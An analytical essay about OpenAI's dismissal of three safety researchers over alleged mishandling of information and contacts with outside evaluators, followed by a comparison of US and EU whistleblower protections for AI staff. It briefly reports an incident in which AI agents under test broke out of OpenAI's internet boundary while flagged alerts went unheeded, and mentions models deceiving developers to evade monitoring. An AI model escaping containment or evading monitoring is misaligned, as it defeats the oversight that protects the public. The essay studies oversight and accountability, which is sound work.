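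METR knows what Korbak sent it but declined to comment to NPR. It had reason to stay silent whatever he had done, because it needs OpenAI's cooperation for future work and would not want to harm a former contact. Comparing Korbak's messages to METR with the policy in force when he sent each one would settle most of this charge.

OpenAI has been less direct about METR in public than Korbak says it was in private. It told Forlini that all three had violated its information policies, without linking the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the problem. A change in the stated reason can indicate pretext, but the only public evidence of what OpenAI said at the meeting is Korbak's memory. People often miss things while being fired, and notes from the meeting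 would show whether the head of safety mentioned anything else.

OpenAI told Balesni in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, and he denied sharing any. His work was to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required talking to people outside OpenAI.

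According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work. Balesni checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, also said he had removed a sensitive detail from the document he shared. In both cases, the employee edited his own document and so decided for himself what was sensitive, and the company may disagree. "Checked in" could mean that a manager approved the edited document or that Balesni mentioned it in a meeting. An email approving the document would be strong evidence in his favour.

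### The Signal chats

The phone check comes from a later report. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly fired the three after finding the disappearing messages. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that they were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

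Signal can delete messages after a set time. This would be useful to someone leaking secrets, but also to someone worried about losing their phone. Ilya Sutskever sent OpenAI's directors his memo about Altman in a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of all AI safety researchers use disappearing messages, and that nine in ten of those who leak secrets do. If OpenAI had thought there was a 5% chance that a particular researcher was leaking, learning that the researcher used disappearing messages should have raised its estimate to about 9%. Using them is poor evidence of a leak on its own, and OpenAI would have needed other evidence to be confident.

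The deleted Signal messages are better evidence that the three researchers broke company procedures than that they leaked secrets. OpenAI said on 1 October that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". If they discussed sensitive work on Signal, they may have broken those procedures even if Greenblatt learned no secrets. Deleting messages also prevents a company from finding out what information it has lost. OpenAI was facing questions from Congress about the Hugging Face incident that summer, so it had good reason to want staff messages about it kept. But the three may have talked to Greenblatt only about published research or personal matters, which no rule about sensitive information would cover.

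Greenblatt has denied receiving secrets, and colleagues have vouched for him. His testimony matters because he read the messages, though he would have a strong reason to deny it if he had received secrets. His colleagues can say whether he has kept confidences before, but they don't know what was in the messages unless they saw them.

The researchers seem to have let OpenAI look at their phones, which counts slightly in their favour. It would count for more if the messages had still been there to read. Because of the check, other employees who have used a personal phone to talk to a journalist or a regulator now have to consider that the company may ask to see it.

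### The executive's inbox

Wang wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. Her reply is the most detailed of the three. In the letter, she and her colleagues write that she had permission to access the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. They write that her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to end the access.

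Most of this should be easy to check. OpenAI would have her requests to IT, her message to the executive, and probably a log of which emails she opened. If she asked IT to remove her access before she opened the email, and opened only that one, dismissing her for it would be very harsh, and it would be reasonable to look for another motive. If the log shows that she opened many of the executive's messages over several weeks, her account is not credible.

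Early coverage treated three different cases as one. The first reports described three researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety group, but Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her did not involve outsiders.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Journal on 1 October that the three had broken policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. "Accessing" fits the inbox episode, and OpenAI used the word a week before Wang described that episode in public, so the company probably did not come up with the episode as a reason later to answer her criticism.

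### The leak and the "pattern of misconduct"

The three also answered accusations that OpenAI had not made publicly. They denied being the source for The Information's article, which they said was about supposed new model architectures that would be harder to monitor. They said they had no reason to leak the information, because the leak undermined their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits. This argument is plausible but doesn't settle who the source was. A company that learns a competitor is using such a technique may be tempted to copy it, but someone who wanted OpenAI to stop using it might have hoped that publicity would help.

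It is also unclear what information OpenAI was worried about. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could mean the company's computer systems, whereas Free Press Journal describes the design of its models. The difference matters because a diagram of the systems used in the Hugging Face tests might have helped METR's inquiry, while a new model design would be much more valuable to a competitor.

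The researchers had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board. They said OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had no chance to reply.

OpenAI's broadest charge is that its investigation found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once. If true, this especially weakens Wang's defence, because one accident that she reported promptly would not explain a second violation. But OpenAI hasn't said what the other violations were, so nobody outside the company can judge them.

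There are good reasons not to publish such details, since describing a leaked design would spread it further and former employees have some claim to privacy. But neither reason explains why OpenAI would withhold the details from the three researchers themselves. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't, because "our firing was pretextual".

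The lack of written reasons is weaker evidence of a pretext than he suggested. A cautious lawyer may advise an at-will employer to write down as little as possible, because the dismissed employee could use it in court. That advice protects a company whether its real reason is good or bad. But without written reasons, outsiders have no grounds for taking OpenAI's word about a pattern.

### Unclear rules or a pretext

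The complaints in the letter differ from those in the posts on X. In the letter, the three argue that they followed the norms of the time, and that if conduct considered normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, their former colleagues could no longer tell what was allowed. They do not claim that OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns. In his post, however, Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang warned those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

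If the letter is right, OpenAI's stated reason may be the true one, and its fault was tightening the rules without warning and applying them to people who had relied on the old ones. That would be unfair and could silence other staff, but it wouldn't be retaliation. If the posts are right, OpenAI used the information rules as an excuse. The researchers may believe both accounts, since they addressed the letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies and the posts on X to the public. But evidence that the rules were unclear does little to show that OpenAI was punishing dissent.

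OpenAI denied both versions, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the policies were clear. In the internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, the research leader wrote that the company doesn't fire employees for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. The memo was written about a week after the dismissals, when staff were already arguing about them, so it is closer to a company statement than to a record of why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

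One recommendation OpenAI endorsed was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That casts some doubt on its claim that the three had violated clear policies. A company can have clear rules about confidential documents and vague ones about dealing with evaluators, but the accusations against Korbak and Balesni seem to involve both. The best evidence of whether the rules were clear would be the policies themselves, with the dates on which OpenAI adopted them.

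The pretext theory also has a gap, because a retaliation claim needs a concern that the employer punished someone for raising, and the three haven't publicly identified one. Wang's connection with pacing is a candidate, but 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter, and there is no public sign that the company dismissed many of them. Korbak's work on the fall in monitorability and what he told METR about the break-in could each have embarrassed the company. His case would be considerably stronger if he gave a manager a report in September that the company disliked.

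It would also help to know how OpenAI chose whose phones to check, and how it treated other employees who dealt with METR that summer. If it asked everyone who knew about the technique in The Information's article, it was running an ordinary leak inquiry, but it was singling people out if it asked only those close to outside safety groups.

### The case for strict rules

The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, Free Press Journal reports. Nobody has suggested that the three researchers were involved. But a company that thinks someone has been recording its leaders will probably become less tolerant of staff who use unapproved channels or access other people's inboxes. This could explain why conduct that was normal in August became a firing offence in September, even if OpenAI was not hostile to safety research. Aschenbrenner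 had complained in 2023 that OpenAI's security was far too weak, and the company would have had to enforce its rules more strictly to satisfy him.

Strict rules also protect against honest mistakes. A trustworthy outside researcher may still lose his phone or have it hacked. If each employee can decide which outsiders to trust, the company's secrets are only as safe as the most careless of them. In comments quoted by Nolan, Charlie Bullock of the legal policy group LawAI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. He declined to judge the dismissals until he knew what the three had shared and with whom.

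The argument for secrecy is hardest to apply to Korbak and Balesni's subject, because warning an outside expert that a new architecture will make a model's reasoning unreadable requires describing some of the design. If only the company decides who may hear about the design, it is judging a risk that it has a commercial reason to take.

An approved evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement, similar to the independent body that signers of the Right to Warn letter wanted, could avoid most of these problems. Strict rules against other channels are easier to defend once staff have that one. When OpenAI dismissed the researchers, Altman had promised such access but the company had not yet signed agreements with the evaluators, so its staff had fewer alternatives than they would have had two months later.

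Many people took sides before these arguments had been made. Casar wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and asked what it was hiding. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), published on the day of the first report, took its headline from the remark. At that point the three researchers had not yet given their side, and the public didn't know what they had allegedly shared.

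### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to continue a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

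"Apparent whistleblowers" doesn't fit the researchers' own account very well, because they say that they shared nothing confidential and that talking to outsiders was part of their work. The label might fit better if OpenAI's suspicion, which they deny, is correct, because someone who told Greenblatt about a dangerous design could have been trying to warn people.

On a separate subject, the House lawmakers wrote in their letter, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. This account is second-hand at best, since the lawmakers were repeating a newspaper's report of a conversation inside the company.

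Later events make the warning look sound. Drawing on the reports into the incident, Casar wrote in his September letter that agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and each time the company let the tests continue. On the day of the House letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built those monitors knowing what had gone wrong, so they might do less well against something new, but the result still supports the two employees' point that better monitoring could have caught the problem earlier.

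The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered Casar on 31 August. His office's August letter had asked whether OpenAI monitored the agent during the incident, and whether models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default. Both questions were about the monitoring itself, so OpenAI could have answered them accurately without mentioning the warnings. But a company that wanted Congress to understand the incident would probably have said that its staff had foreseen the weakness.

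Knowing who the two employees were would be very useful. If they still work at OpenAI and have suffered no penalty, that supports the company's claim that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. If one of them was Korbak, Balesni or Wang, that would give the pretext theory something it has lacked, a specific warning that executives had reason to resent. The House letter, as Constantin describes it, doesn't connect the warnings with the three researchers.

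OpenAI had no legal duty to answer the lawmakers, because a letter from members of Congress isn't a subpoena. Casar had already called its August reply insufficient. A useful answer would describe the kind of information each researcher shared, without revealing it, and give the date of the policy each one broke. A general statement that OpenAI protects employees who speak up would add nothing to what it said in October. California's attorney general has more power to get answers. According to Nolan, he issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals. But the subpoena was part of a cybersecurity inquiry, so it may reveal more about the ignored warnings than about why OpenAI fired the researchers.

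### METR's return in November

In their letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it was still committed to bringing evaluators in. In mid-November it named METR as one of four embedded assessors in an announcement titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

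OpenAI didn't end its work with METR, so the more serious fear was wrong. Whether the fear about access was right depends on how closely METR's access under the agreement matches the employee-like access Altman had promised.

The agreement is evidence against the possibility that OpenAI dismissed the researchers because it wanted METR out. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone in October had put the chance of that motive at 30%. If OpenAI did want METR out, there might still have been a 20% chance that public pressure would lead it to sign by November, compared with an 80% chance of signing if it didn't. The signing should then lower the estimate from 30% to about 10%.

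OpenAI's signing of METR is much weaker evidence about the other explanations. OpenAI would have signed METR if the three had broken clear rules, but it might equally have done so if it wanted to punish three outspoken employees, or to ensure outsiders got information only through people it had chosen. A company can welcome an evaluator whose access it controls and still resent employees who talk to that evaluator freely.

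The prediction may also have helped prevent OpenAI from dropping METR. By mid-November the three had published their letter, OpenAI had repeated its commitment in reply, and twenty members of Congress had asked about the dismissals. Dropping METR then would have seemed to prove the researchers right. OpenAI may never have considered doing so, but that it kept METR doesn't show that the fear was foolish in October.

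Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found, was one of the other three assessors, so OpenAI was evidently not avoiding every group with ties to the people it had dismissed. The four did not include Redwood, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident alongside METR. Redwood may not have wanted such an agreement, or OpenAI may have preferred larger organisations. If OpenAI left Redwood out because of Greenblatt's chats, that would suggest it really suspected a leak, whether or not there had been one.

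## Which disclosures the law protects

Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs after talking to outside safety organisations, and no American law clearly protects such conversations. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. It has many separate statutes, each covering certain people, subjects and recipients of disclosures.

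The table compares the laws that matter most to staff at frontier developers. The last row is a bill that Congress has not passed, so it does not yet protect anyone.

| Law | Who | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific, substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of the state's AI transparency act | State attorney general; a federal authority; a manager; a covered colleague with power to act | Court orders and legal fees, on top of other state remedies |
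| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | A suspected violation of a law or rule | A government agency; a manager; a colleague with power to act | Damages and legal fees |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Suspected fraud on shareholders, certain other frauds, or a breach of securities rules | A federal agency; Congress; a manager; a colleague with power to act | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal costs |
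| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | An internal channel; a public authority; under some conditions, the public | Compensation, interim relief, immunity for necessary disclosures |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law; a poor response to a substantial, specific danger; weak security against theft | A regulator or law enforcement agency; Congress; a manager; a colleague with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

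### SB 53 in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its own whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or damage, a loss of control that hurts or kills someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. A tester who looks for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, but Jacob Coxon, who trained models, probably would not have. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

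A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
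- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out a lot of harm. Suppose a chatbot encourages vulnerable people to hurt themselves, and a hundred of them are seriously injured over a year. These are separate incidents, and they don't obviously take any of the three forms. Devin Kim's complaints about racial bias at xAI would also have fallen outside the definition, though his warning about biological weapons might have met it. The numerical thresholds apply to foreseeable risk, so employees can report a danger before the actual harm reaches them.

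A covered employee may also report any breach of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which SB 53 created, with no casualty threshold. The act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that violates its published framework therefore now breaks California law. Bommasani and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

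Sayidali and colleagues describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, which overlooks reports of violations of the act. Protection for these reports matters even more to people outside the safety teams. SB 53 expressly preserves section 1102.5, the general law that Kim is using, for employees who report a violation of the act but don't count as covered under it. An engineer who trains models is protected if she tells the attorney general that her company ignored its published framework, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no law. The word "illusion" in Winshell's title is therefore too strong, although the gap is real.

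SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general (who also runs a hotline), a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Oddly, the law omits the state's Office of Emergency Services from this list, even though it requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An employee who reported to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5 for protection, and so would need to suspect a violation.

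Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it may withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. Such a rule could have helped OpenAI's staff in 2023, because it sends complaints about a chief executive to the board without going through him. In a team of five, however, the subject of a report may be able to identify who wrote it.

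Companies must tell covered employees about these rights. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) counts this requirement among the law's strengths. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order before the case is over. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order may help a safety researcher more than damages would, because her knowledge of a company's models will be out of date long before a trial. If she sues, the burden of proof follows the two-step test that Kim's case illustrates. From 2027 the attorney general must send the legislature an anonymised annual report on the disclosures his office has reviewed, which should show whether anyone is using the law.

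### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect more people and cover more dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025. It covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, without setting a minimum number of deaths or listing the ways a disaster must happen. Sayidali and colleagues say federal employees have had this standard for decades. An employee who reported the self-harm in the chatbot example would have a much better case under this wording than under SB 53.

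The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, which were the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors. If the bill had been law in 2023, OpenAI could hardly have disputed that the memo's subject qualified, though it could still have argued that the directors were not the right recipients.

The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but not reports of the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for an advocacy group that supports the bill, want Congress to delete those words. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This worry is reasonable but slightly overstated, because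 the bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that what she reports is a violation, even if she is wrong about the company's response. She would still need to know something about that response, however, and the company may not have told her.

No contract, including an arbitration agreement, could waive an employee's rights under the bill. In OpenAI's 2024 exit papers, departing staff gave up whistleblowing claims and agreed to arbitrate disputes, but neither promise would have blocked a claim under this bill. An employee who doesn't know that a clause is void may still obey it, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to forbid companies from discouraging reports.

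They also want it to mention equity. For example, a hypothetical researcher who earns $400,000 a year, has $3 million in unvested shares and loses her job for six months would get $400,000 in double back pay. It is uncertain whether she could recover anything for the shares.

The bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, recorded no action on it after that. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026, but both chambers still had to pass it. The protections were therefore not yet law, and the defence bill would make them law only if its final version included the amendment.

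Congress could also weaken California's existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If it passed, whether SB 53's whistleblower rules stayed in force would depend on the wording of any exception.

### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), or Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. Protection against retaliation for these reports began on 2 August 2026. Before then, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who reported to the European Commission had to rely mainly on confidentiality.

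On the same date, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the act against developers of general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, get access to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, while California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million for each violation of the transparency act. A whistleblower might reasonably consider that difference when deciding whether a report is worth the risk.

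The Directive covers breaches of law and has no separate category for lawful dangers. But the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models that it classes as posing systemic risk, so a company that does nothing about a serious danger may be committing a breach that an employee can report. Employees may also report conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it. European staff can therefore report many of the dangers that American employees would struggle to connect to a specific statute.

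The Directive protects a wide range of people, including contractors' staff, shareholders, board members, unpaid trainees, former workers, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. Once someone shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify its actions. She also isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. As under the federal bill, no contract can take these rights away.

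The AI Office accepts reports through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which is open to people with a professional connection to a developer. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. eucrim reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and aims to give feedback on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. People without such a connection can use a separate complaint tool, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*.

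Most of the disputes at American AI companies, however, arose in California. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, advises that the Directive protects people whose contracts fall under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool to report her employer to the AI Office, but if the company identifies and dismisses her, the Directive probably won't help. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover breaches of foreign law either, so her best protection is to remain anonymous.

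### What changes when a company lists its shares

Any American company, listed or not, must let people contact the SEC, the financial regulator, about possible violations of securities law. SEC Rule 21F-17, published in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to impede such contact, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements relied on this rule. In a case about agreements with outside investors, a federal judge in New York held that the rule covers "any individual", not just employees, according to Mondaq's *SEC and CFTC Step Up Enforcement of Whistleblower Protection in Confidentiality Agreements*.

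Employers have complained that the rule leaves them too little room to protect secrets. The law firm Proskauer criticised an SEC order against an executive who had restricted an employee's access to company systems. The firm argued that the employer seemed to legitimately fear that the employee would share confidential information, and that the order didn't clearly show the employer knew he was trying to contact the SEC. AI companies could easily face the same problem, because a company that suspects a leak will want to lock the person out, as Google did with Margaret Mitchell.

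Rule 21F-17 protects employees' communication with the SEC, but it doesn't give a dismissed employee her job back. Employees of listed companies can seek reinstatement under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), the law Boeing's auditors relied on. Anthropic's employees gained its protection when the company went public in November 2026. Google's employees already had it, because the act covers subsidiaries and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed.

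Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of fraud, so it may protect an employee who reports that her company misled investors about a model, but not one who reports only that the model is dangerous. Suppose a listed developer says in a filing that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, and an employee learns that it skipped the test. If she reasonably believes that the company is deceiving its shareholders, the law protects her when she reports this to her manager, Congress or a federal agency. She doesn't have to work in safety, and nobody has to be in danger. But if the filing warned investors that the company might shorten or skip its tests, the law probably doesn't protect her. The protection depends on what the company chose to promise, and its lawyers can draft filings that promise little.

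An employee also has only 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department. Kim sued xAI almost nine months after his dismissal, and under that law the delay alone could have ended his case. If the department hasn't decided within another 180 days, the employee can go to federal court and ask for a jury. The act also bars employers from forcing such a claim into arbitration.

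### Four ways to report one skipped test

Suppose a safety tester at a large developer in California finds that her company released a model without running a biological-weapons test that its published framework requires.

If a covered employee sends her manager a memo reporting that the company skipped a test its framework promised, SB 53 protects her because she is reporting a breach of the transparency act. Section 1102.5 probably protects her too. Sarbanes-Oxley also protects her if the company is listed and she explains how the skipped test misled investors. Posting the same memo to an all-staff mailing list is much riskier, because SB 53 protects disclosures to colleagues only if they are covered employees with power to investigate or fix the problem. If the framework never promised the test, skipping it is not a breach, and SB 53 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe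 that the release poses a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A colleague who trains models would have no protection in that case unless she could identify another law that the company had broken.

A report to the state attorney general is the safest of the four for a covered employee. SB 53 names the attorney general as a recipient, bars the company from using a contract to prevent the report, and exempts the report from public-records requests. The model trainer could make the same report under section 1102.5 if the trainer suspected a violation. Sarbanes-Oxley would add little protection because it lists federal agencies but not state ones. A careful employee of a publicly traded company might therefore send separate reports to the attorney general and the SEC.

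The tester might instead send a private message to an outside evaluator such as METR. A specialist would understand the problem faster than most government lawyers, but METR isn't her manager, her colleague or a public authority, so none of the American laws in the table clearly covers the message. The federal bill wouldn't change this. The Directive wouldn't protect the message even if she worked in Paris, because it covers only reports through an internal channel, reports to an authority and disclosures to the public. However, the Directive lets a company appoint a third party to run its internal channel, so a developer could appoint an evaluator to receive protected reports. An employee whose job includes talking to the evaluator also has the company's permission, but the company may disagree about what it permitted. Korbak said his job included such conversations, and he was dismissed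 over a disagreement of this kind.

If an employee reports her company to the attorney general and later leaks the story to a newspaper, SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley don't protect the leak, as Boeing's auditors found under Sarbanes-Oxley. Her earlier report would stay protected, but the company could say it dismissed her only for the leak, and it might well prove this if it had dismissed other leakers. She would have more protection if she worked in Paris. The EU Directive lets her go public if she first reported to the AI Office and it took no appropriate action in time, normally three months. She can skip the wait if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little. She may reveal only what is reasonably necessary to show the breach, which might allow her to publish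 one page of a test report but not the whole design of the model.

### Protecting reports of lawful danger

The main argument for protecting such reports is that AI develops faster than the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a letter in which groups supporting the federal bill wrote that earlier whistleblowers had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". A rule that protects only reports of lawbreaking also favors employees who frame their concerns in legal terms. Kim's suit may depend on whether his August report mentioned a legal violation, which has little to do with whether Grok was dangerous.

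The case against protecting disclosures about danger starts from how much researchers disagree about what is dangerous. If the risk of extinction is as high as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic believes, almost any work on more capable models is dangerous, and an employee who objected to her company's whole strategy might claim protection for saying so. The company would then have to defend every later decision about her pay or her job. Companies also can't list in advance everything that an employee might reasonably call dangerous, whereas they can train managers to follow a statute.

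Requiring a danger to be "specific" addresses part of this objection. Coxon's warning that humanity will probably lose control of AI is a forecast about an industry and would be hard to call a specific danger. A tester's finding that one model gives usable instructions for making a virus is specific. Borderline cases would remain, and judges would need some years to sort them out. But a mistaken report to a regulator usually takes up some of an official's time and causes the company some embarrassment, whereas far more harm could follow if nobody dares to make a true one. The case for extending protection is therefore strong as long as the report goes to a manager or a public authority. It is weaker for disclosures to the press, because a mistake or a secret can't be taken back once it is published.

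California has already accepted the principle for its covered employees. It set the threshold at 50 casualties and protected the staff most likely to recognise such a danger. The state could lower the threshold to cover more kinds of harm, or protect more of the employees who might witness a danger. Protecting more employees looks easier to defend, because a catastrophic risk is the same whether a pretraining engineer or a tester finds it.

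### Protecting outside evaluators and those who talk to them

Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to cover people who work for evaluators. An evaluator's researcher may see that a developer published only its flattering results, or set up a test to understate what a model can do. If she tells a regulator, the developer can end its partnership with her employer. But the developer doesn't employ her, and often doesn't pay her organisation either, so the bill's definitions leave her out. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. There are precedents for this, since Congress already protects employees of federal contractors, and the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

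Extending retaliation protection to outside evaluators is difficult because developers give them access voluntarily. If every decision to end a partnership could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious company might offer less access or choose less critical evaluators. The usual remedies, reinstatement and back pay, also make little sense for someone the developer never employed. If the law required developers to accept outside testing, the protection would pose less risk to access and be much easier to justify. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties and to report how far those third parties were involved.

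A separate and more doubtful proposal would protect a developer's own employees when they disclose information to an evaluator. Evaluators could offer expertise that a state attorney general's office may lack, such as the ability to judge whether a new architecture makes a model harder to monitor. But the employee would be deciding alone what to tell a private organisation whose staff may later join a competitor. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures.

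A narrower rule could protect only disclosures made to an evaluator that the company has already given access under a confidentiality agreement, and only about the systems or incidents that agreement covers. Because the company would have chosen the recipient and bound it to secrecy, it would have little basis to object that its secrets had gone to an outsider. Such a rule would probably have covered what Korbak told METR about the Hugging Face incident, if he kept to that subject. It would have covered the Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt only if they were about the same incident and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI was still in force.

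## What AI companies promise staff who raise concerns

When no law protects a disclosure, an employee has to rely on her employer's promises. AIWI warns that a company's internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless the company expressly grants them, and that the at-will terms in most American technology contracts usually let managers dismiss people despite the policy. If a company breaks its own rule against retaliation, the employee may have no claim under that rule, though the breach could help her in a lawsuit under a whistleblower statute.

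AIWI also suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research that found that more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases under the federal statutes involve people who had reported internally. But most people who report a problem do so internally, so they would make up most of the cases even if internal reports were no riskier than external ones.

### OpenAI's policy

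OpenAI's revised Raising Concerns Policy, published on 12 January 2026, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, where the Whistleblower Directive protects them. A researcher who leaves the San Francisco office and then reports a problem therefore has no express promise from OpenAI under the policy.

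OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, the legal department, security investigators or the Compliance team. They can also use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports in writing or by voice and lets Compliance ask follow-up questions without learning the reporter's identity. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. After some investigations, including those into retaliation, it may check on the person who reported 30 to 45 days later, but a manager could wait until after that check to retaliate.

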